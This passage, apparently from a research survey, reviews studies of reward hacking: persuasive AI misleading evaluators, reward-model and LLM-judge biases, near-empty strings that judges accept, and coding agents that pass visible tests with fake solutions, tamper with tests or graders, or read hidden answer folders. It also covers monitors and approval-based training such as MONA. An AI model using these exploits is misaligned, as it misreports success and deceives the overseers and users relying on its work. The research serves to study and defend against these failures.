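In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effects on both attitudes and donations faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and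 a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Persuading a member of the public differs from misleading a paid evaluator. A policy position has no answer key, so nobody could reward these participants for a correct verdict, and changing their minds was not necessarily a mistake. The AI systems were also told to persuade. The experiments therefore measure an ability that training on approval could draw on, not how often it does. The fading of the persuasive effect matters little when evaluators grade single outputs, because each score enters the training data soon after the evaluator gives it.

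### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that true claims are much more persuasive than false ones. If they were, training a system to persuade would also push it toward the truth. Across 13 groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. They take this to suggest that making more claims persuades people whether or not the claims are accurate. Averages from 13 groups are weak evidence for that, especially since someone who makes more claims will usually make more accurate ones too.

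An experiment with right and wrong answers comes closer to the evaluator's situation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to state falsehoods. In the last discussion, which was about a question the student had little confidence in, the model always argued against the student's choice.

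In the first of their four experiments, the model won that last discussion 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. True answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. The questions were hard and the students unsure, which favours deception, so the rates would probably be lower for an expert grading familiar work.

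Feedback helped people resist wrong advice. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Evaluators of free-form output often lack such feedback, because developers turn to human judgement when they have no answer key. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than a hint that only named the answer, which suggests that the freedom to argue makes a system considerably more influential.

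People can be misled even on questions that require no expertise. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Arguments written by language models raised or lowered the ratings, depending on whether they argued for or against an answer, and could make people rate implausible answers more highly.

The harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas the last column of Wen and colleagues' results gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted. If a system is right 80% of the time and evaluators accept 90% of its right answers, then raising their acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 65% raises false trust from 10% to 15%. In the 2026 study, people judged more answers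 correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust was very high when explanations gave only an answer's merits, and lowest when they gave both its merits and demerits.

### Debate and training for checkability

In a debate, a second system points out the flaws in the first system's answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read in full. The debaters wrote arguments of limited length over several rounds, and software marked which quotations matched the story. More persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues observed the opposite with a single system arguing for its own answer.

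Debate can have this effect because it raises c, the chance that the evaluator discovers an error. A persuasive opponent gains by pointing out false claims, and the quotation check exposes invented evidence, one of the main tricks in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A genuine quotation taken out of context still passes the check, so the judge depends on the opponent to supply the context. Debate therefore works only when an opponent can find an error and explain it to the judge more easily than the other debater can defend it. This is plausible when the answer lies in a text that both debaters can quote, but less plausible for a ten-step plan with one subtle flaw.

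Results from debates between people were already mixed before 2024. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. Chandna and colleagues later adapted Khan and colleagues' judging instructions, including the marks on quotations, for the rerun that reached 72% accuracy. They also gave the reward model the full story in that rerun, so the gain can't be credited to the quotations alone.

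Another approach trains the system to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, repeated a cycle with three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

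The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's convincing mistakes, and the helpful prover learns to write correct solutions in a style that a weak checker can recognize as correct. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training progressed, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same procedure also produced a system that was better at deceiving them.

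The training cycle needs problems with known answers, because developers must tell the verifier which solutions are correct and reward the two provers differently. It is therefore easiest to apply where developers could reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their control experiment. Their answers improved but the arguments for them became unconvincing, and the training cycle offers a remedy for that side effect. For tasks without known answers, developers have to hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over. Kirchner and colleagues showed that it carries over from small verifiers to human readers, but not that it carries over to tasks no one can grade.

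## Features and strings that learned evaluators overrate

A reward model learns from human comparisons, so it picks up many of the signs of quality that people rely on. An LLM judge has its own biases, and Wang and colleagues point out that a system can learn to exploit them. Learned evaluators overrate outputs with stylistic features such as citations, jargon, a confident tone or a neat layout, and they accept some strings that have almost no content. It is easier to stop an evaluator from accepting these strings than from overrating style, because good answers are never empty but often contain features such as citations.

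### Why errors grow outside the training data

A learned evaluator estimates quality from whatever went along with it in the training data. Suppose that quality q and a stylistic feature f both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 in that data. The evaluator can measure f exactly, but its reading s of the quality contains noise with the same variance as quality itself. The best linear estimate of q is then

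0.39·s + 0.37·f.

The weight on f is not a training mistake, since no other linear formula has a smaller average squared error on this data. For a correlation ρ and a noise variance τ², the weight is

τ²ρ/(1 + τ² − ρ²).

This is zero if the evaluator can read quality without noise, and it grows as quality becomes harder to read.

Optimization breaks the correlation that justified the weight on f. In the training data, outputs with f three standard deviations above average were 1.8 standard deviations above average in quality. A system that learns to raise f by three standard deviations without improving quality gains 1.1 points, as much as it would from raising quality by 2.8 standard deviations.

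*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's error into bias and noise. Noise that changes each time an output is scored can make a bad output win a best-of-n selection, but a system can't learn to exploit it. Bias recurs whenever an output has the feature that triggers it, so reinforcement learning can teach a system to produce that feature.

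### Legal answers trained on surface features

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested the extreme case of a proxy reward made only of surface features. It counted the citations, legal terms and words in an answer, compared each count with the typical count in the original model's answers, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They used this reward to train the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from the legal benchmark LegalBench, then tested the model on 320 new questions.

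| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Outputs with a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among those outputs | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while correctness stayed flat. The correlation between them remained near zero and ended at −0.02.

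Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The instructions asked for the yes or no at the end, and outputs were capped at 256 tokens. But the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which don't fit in 256 tokens, so the outputs grew until they hit the limit and often lost the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or simply ran out of room. The results also don't show whether its legal reasoning got worse, because the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the same figure fell from 54% to 20%, which was one right answer out of five.

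Sahoo and Shenk ran the experiment once, with one model, and wrote this proxy by hand. The proxy corresponds to a weight of zero on s in the formula above. A learned reward model would normally give some weight to substance, so a collapse this complete is less likely in ordinary training.

The researchers designed a separate score to flag text that merely looks lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, so the score didn't help identify which answers were right. The researchers also checked whether case names had a plausible form. All 12 names extracted from the trained model's outputs on the smaller test set passed, although some looked like garbled versions of real cases. Both checks relied on the kind of surface features that training had encouraged the model to produce.

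Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a case-law database, asking for the answer first, and adding a reward for correctness. A bare "yes" or "no" scores about −1.1 on their proxy, while outputs in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 points to score as high.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the other kind of exploit in a failed training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a question, a reference answer and the response of the model being trained, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became generic openings with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

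Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on questions from five benchmarks, using ten near-empty responses that were either punctuation or stock openings. Because these responses contained no answers, every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for any string and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
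| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7-billion-parameter judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o accepted outputs containing only punctuation up to about 35% of the time. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Larger judges were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accurate verdicts with few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses. Letting the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

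Hiding the question from the judge worked better on maths than on general reasoning. On GSM8K, the largest Qwen judge accepted 87.6% of the empty responses when it saw the question and none when it didn't. This may be because a judge that sees the question sometimes solves it and compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. On general reasoning questions, which judges often need to see to grade the response, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

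Short outputs can therefore exploit an evaluator as well as long ones. Even a one-token response has about 100,000 possible values, and the system needs only one that the judge accepts for most questions. Such a string is also easy to learn because the system can give the same response to every question. A length limit would still allow it, but requiring a number would exclude it before the judge saw it. The collapse was easy to notice because the responses became very short and the KL divergence surged, but a gradual increase in citations or confidence is harder to detect.

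### Newer judges with a list of criteria

The more recent *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The judge grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that request. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three models on the reference panel.

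| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. It made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. This suggests that the mistakes come from grading against a rubric rather than from quirks of one model.

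A widening gap between two judges' scores is more informative than a constant one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that constant leniency in one judge can't explain why its scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. However, a judge that overrates jargon may produce a widening gap without changing how it scores, because the system uses more jargon as training continues. The comparison should detect this kind of hacking.

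A faultless judge could still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. The researchers had the three panel models compare the original medical model with the version trained under the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of requests. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. The panel rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

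The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were correct or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and judges without a rubric have biases too. But the disagreement shows that even frontier models can reverse their verdict when given a rubric.

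### Biases in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such models. They found several biases:

- **Confidence:** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.
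- **Agreement with the user:** On questions that a model otherwise judged correctly, it preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested that answer.
- **Position:** Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer among the options.
- **Model style:** Scores correlated weakly with how much a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

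One test for length bias used maths problems, because a solution can become longer and stay correct. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The oldest of the five models did better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse, and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

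The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove the old preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. This is plausible, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the models also differ in other ways. Longer answers are sometimes better, and a correction that suits one kind of request may be wrong for another. Averages can hide these differences. One of the newer models penalized wordy solutions to maths problems, even though its scores correlated positively with length across RewardBench 2, at 0.27.

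Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for texts with a feature and for texts without it, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. Before the model computes its score, the method replaces the activation vector h with

h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

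The method reduced the biases about length and expressions of doubt, and it reduced position bias in some of the models. Correcting all three at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the length correction to choose the best of 64 maths solutions produced a small gain in accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues could not use this treatment to reduce agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A good answer should agree with a user who is right, so agreement and correctness overlap in the model's activations. The researchers expect similar difficulty with the bias toward particular writing styles, because style is also hard to separate from content.

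### Retraining the evaluator

Developers who don't want to restrict outputs can instead retrain the evaluator on outputs it overrates, labelled as bad. Zhao and colleagues did this for near-empty responses. They kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments included none of the ten test strings, yet the retrained evaluator rejected those strings almost every time.

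The repair did little harm to normal grading. The judge's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.91 for a judge trained without the fragments. The judge trained without them already had an average acceptance rate of only 1.1%, so most of the improvement over an untrained model came from ordinary training as a judge. The fragments mainly helped with the worst cases, lowering the highest acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

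Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for failures by training a language model to write responses that one reward model rated above average and another rated very low. The method found failures in three leading reward models, and people confirmed between 79% and 100% of the failures. One model overrated responses that merely repeated the request, another text with nonsense in the middle, and the third text without punctuation.

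Bukharin and colleagues then applied the method to their own reward models. They added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data, retrained, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. In a test with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training improved only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

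This is good evidence that retraining fixes the failures developers have found and others like them, but weaker evidence that few failures remain. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a different judge retrained with Zhao and colleagues' recipe still accepted 15.0% of a wider set of bad responses not seen in training. Retraining on a broader collection lowered this to 10.0%.

Bukharin and colleagues search for outputs on which two reward models disagree, so they miss any output that both overrate. Their three leading models mostly had different weaknesses, which helps the search, but all five of Fein and colleagues' models overrated confidence. Adding more examples of the same failures doesn't solve this, and adding many more than 1,000 made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. Wang and colleagues warn that when evaluators and systems repeatedly adapt to each other, they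 may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Even a search without such gaps can miss rare failures. Suppose that one output in 10,000 exploits a repaired evaluator. A test of 3,000 outputs would find no exploit 74% of the time. Sahoo and Shenk's small training run scored about 15,000 outputs, and a run of that size would have a 78% chance of producing at least one exploit. Training would then make similar outputs more common. Developers would have to keep testing and retraining the evaluator while the system learned.

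Two methods change the rubric instead of the judge. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the list the system optimizes against changes during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Like retraining the judge, both methods leave the output space the same size, so correcting the score of one overrated output may just leave another with the highest score.

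## Code and plans that pass the check without doing the task

Evaluators usually judge a program by running tests instead of reading the code. Each test checks the program's output for one input, so it shows only how the program behaves on that input. A coding agent, which writes, runs and revises code on its own, may also be able to open the test files or change the program that computes its score. Code can therefore score well without doing its task or persuading anyone that it does. Wen and colleagues found that people also approve wrong programs, but a person can notice that the code looks odd.

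### What tests and proofs can establish

Suppose a program fails on 1% of the inputs its users will supply, and the evaluator draws 59 tests at random from those inputs. The program has a 55% chance of passing all 59, and would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500. These figures apply only if the system writing the program can't see the tests. If it can, it may write a program that is right on exactly those inputs, and a perfect score is then no evidence that the program works on the rest.

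Features also have to work together. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 100 features has 4,950. A developer who writes one test per feature leaves a larger share of the program's behaviour untested as the program grows.

Examining the code itself runs into a different limit, Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list correctly, rather than how it is written. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alibaba's Qwen Team cites the theorem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) to support its view that a perfect verifier for code is unrealistic. But the theorem only rules out a checker that settles every case. Developers can still prove properties of particular programs, and a checker can reject any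 program it can't settle, so a developer could accept only programs that come with a proof.

A simpler programming language can make some properties checkable. If the language has no unlimited loops or recursion, every program in it eventually stops. If it has no commands for files or networks, no program in it can open the tests. The evaluator may also be able to check every input. For example, if a rule for reordering a spare part reads only the stock level, from 0 to 999, and the day of the week, it has 7,000 possible inputs. A computer can run the rule on all of them and confirm that it never orders more than 500 units.

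This approach soon reaches its limits. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10^22 years. A proof might cover them all at once, but if a language allows ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers of any size, there may be no algorithm that can always tell whether two of its programs agree on every input, even when every program is guaranteed to stop. Using a simple language also doesn't help if the designers forgot a requirement. The evaluator can confirm that the rule respects the limit of 500 units and still miss that it orders parts for a machine the company is about to retire.

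### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test scores can diverge from working software. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that it can run while it works. Afterwards, the researchers run held-out tests that the agent never saw. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average.

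The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all of this in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and the researchers' own solution to each task passes both sets of tests. They define the reward hacking gap as

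gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though none eliminated them.

The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of code in the researchers' solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines. The largest gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The trend's R² was only 0.21, so most of the variation had causes other than size.

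In these experiments, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and chose which to develop further. The typical gap between visible and held-out test scores never disappeared as the search continued, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. In one run, the agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that stored the expected answers to the visible tests. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it because it had access only to the visible score.

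The same researchers found a similar pattern in earlier work on speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure each program's speed in isolation, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps of search to 58 after 100.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when an agent could combine the features but had no incentive to, but they can't give it an ability it lacks.

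Even a thorough set of tests can omit a whole kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, which checked only that valid programs ran correctly. On SpecBench, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures involved invalid programs, which it accepted instead of rejecting.

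### Hacking and ordinary failure

SpecBench defines reward hacking broadly, counting any positive gap. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) caution that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show hacking, because an ordinary mistake can have the same effect. To look for hacking on two standard coding benchmarks, they had a language model examine each solution for signs of an exploit, such as fixed answers copied from the visible tests. The model's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones.

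The caution applies to much of SpecBench. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. In most failures, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from a joined table. Nearly every agent also passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between the visible and held-out scores is close to 100 minus the held-out score. The gap may therefore be larger on larger tasks mainly because those tasks are harder.

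A broken database's perfect test score misleads the user whether the agent altered the test files or couldn't make the database's features work together. But the remedy depends on the cause, because locking the test files only prevents the agent from altering them.

Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment in which an agent receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a test in another, and may edit both. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle, or by changing the puzzle or the test. The researchers check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know when the agent has cheated.

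The researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning in this environment, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a common step before reinforcement learning. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, one model that had not previously cheated did so on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples first, cheating stayed near zero. A test that accepts cheats can therefore let bad examples into the training data and later reward the same behaviour during reinforcement learning.

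The hacking also spread to other tasks. After one coding model was trained on the puzzles, hacks rose from 4% to 41% of its apparent successes on a standard benchmark. The benchmark called for a different kind of hack from the puzzles, so the model had learned more than one kind. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to frontier systems.

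### Kinds of hack and how often they occur

The Qwen Team reviewed the full records of one of its models repairing software, including the commands the model ran and the files it opened. The team had already removed some opportunities for cheating, for instance by deleting later versions of the code from each project's history. It sorted the remaining suspicious behaviour into seven kinds.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
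|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring a repair to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up an existing repair elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The overall pass rate was 60.0%, so only the last two kinds were associated with a higher than average chance of passing. The others may still have helped, because an agent may be more likely to try them on hard tasks, where it would usually have failed anyway.

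The team then trained the model with a monitor that reduced the reward for suspicious actions. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that the model passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed without flagged behaviour rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by about 8 points. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final count, so a hack it failed to recognize would count as a legitimate pass. The team kept updating the monitor during training because new shortcuts could emerge as the model improved.

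Hacking is much more common when the agent also controls the evidence for its success. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. A separate evaluator read the full record of each session and used automatic checks for actions such as reading hidden labels or changing the grader. The models hacked in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, where they could design experiments and report their own findings, compared with 2.9% of attempts at narrower tasks that required a specific working program. In one open-ended task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

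This tenfold difference fits the idea that a narrower output space leaves fewer ways to cheat. But the two groups of tasks also differed in subject and in how easy their graders were to fool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output space. A direct test would give the same task to two groups of agents and let only one group choose how to report the result.

### Telling agents not to cheat

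The simplest defense is an instruction to the agent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven agents that had to build statistical models from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a held-out one. In one task, the public test set repeated people or devices from the training data, so an agent could look up their past results instead of finding a general pattern. The agents could ignore the shortcuts, and two language models judged whether they did.

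The judges found hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did little work, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A warning that named several kinds of shortcut lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it didn't help.

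Some of these verdicts are debatable for agents that received no warning. The instructions told agents to maximize the public score, and looking up a returning customer's past results is a sensible method if the same customers will come back. The 54.0% is stronger evidence because those agents had an explicit warning against this kind of overlap. Most agents also showed in their records that they recognized the problem while exploiting it.

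Warnings had a larger effect on some newer models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the solution and tests for each of 89 computing tasks in a folder the agent could find, and used software to record whether the agent opened them.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning not to exploit weaknesses | 15.9% | 59.8% |
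| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The other three agents, including one that used Claude Opus 5, showed the same downward pattern as GPT-5.6 Sol. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because developers rarely know which weakness an agent will find. The figures leave out other hacks, so they are lower bounds on cheating overall. But they may overstate dishonesty in the runs without a warning, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for and didn't forbid anyone to open them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 also openly reported that it had read the solution.

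Even an explicit ban leaves room for interpretation. One agent that was told not to read a folder's contents argued that it could still run the programs inside. A file permission that blocks all access would have prevented both.

### Plans and step-by-step approval

A plan is harder to check than a program because, until someone carries it out, the evaluator has only the plan, the accompanying explanation and a forecast of its results. Waiting to judge the plan by its actual results would give the system a reason to tamper with them, as the power-grid agent did when it altered its simulator.

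Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Training can therefore favour a step whose only benefit is that it makes later scores easier to obtain. MONA gives each step credit only for

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, which the overseer must make without observing what happens next. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns to take the steps that the overseer expects to be useful. MONA turns an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agent into a training method.

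For example, suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Thorough tests score 0.9 and lead to code that scores 0.6, while trivial tests score 0.8 and lead to code that scores 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because the two scores total 1.8 rather than 1.5. MONA favours the thorough tests because it rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, not for the code's later score.

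Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A language model graded the tests, and the code was graded against those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too simple, and code that passed them but did badly on better held-out tests. MONA scored lower in training but produced better code. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

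They tested MONA in two other settings:

- **Loan applications:** The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. With MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.
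- **A camera in a simple grid world:** The agent had to push one box into a hole under a camera that ended the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box.

The loan experiment also shows why approval must not depend on results. In a variation, a fixed copy of the decision-making model used each summary to decide on the loan, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned even though each step still got credit only for its own score.

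Approval has to favour the honest step at least slightly. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told Daniel Filan in an interview that if the overseer rated trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. The outcome would depend on what the agent tended to write before training. Lindner thought the grading model in the experiment probably favoured comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried a grader that actually judged correctness alone.

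Filan also raised an objection from Richard Ngo, a researcher who has criticized this kind of training. The overseer approves a step by predicting where it will lead, and a step can be designed to make that prediction wrong. MONA removes the reward for a bad result that the overseer didn't foresee, but it doesn't remove the reward for misleading the overseer now. Lindner replied that such a step would have to look at least as good as an honest one, and that the bad steps a system finds by default usually look strange. His reply is plausible for tampering with a camera but less convincing for a long plan with a good explanation and one hidden flaw.

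MONA also limits performance, because an agent that learns only from steps its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They propose the method for future systems whose strategies people can no longer judge by their results, and don't recommend it for present-day ones.

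It is still unclear how much performance drops when the overseer is imperfect. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original project's data that the grid-world agent hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat at it.

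### Restrictions on code

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. For code, this means small changes, each approved separately. A small change has less room for a hidden trick, and MONA removes the incentive to spread a trick over several changes. But many failures in SpecBench came from interactions between features that each worked alone, so a reviewer must also consider how a change fits with the rest of the program. Small errors also add up over many changes. A 10,000-line program written in 50-line changes takes 200 of them. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that passes review, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 87%.

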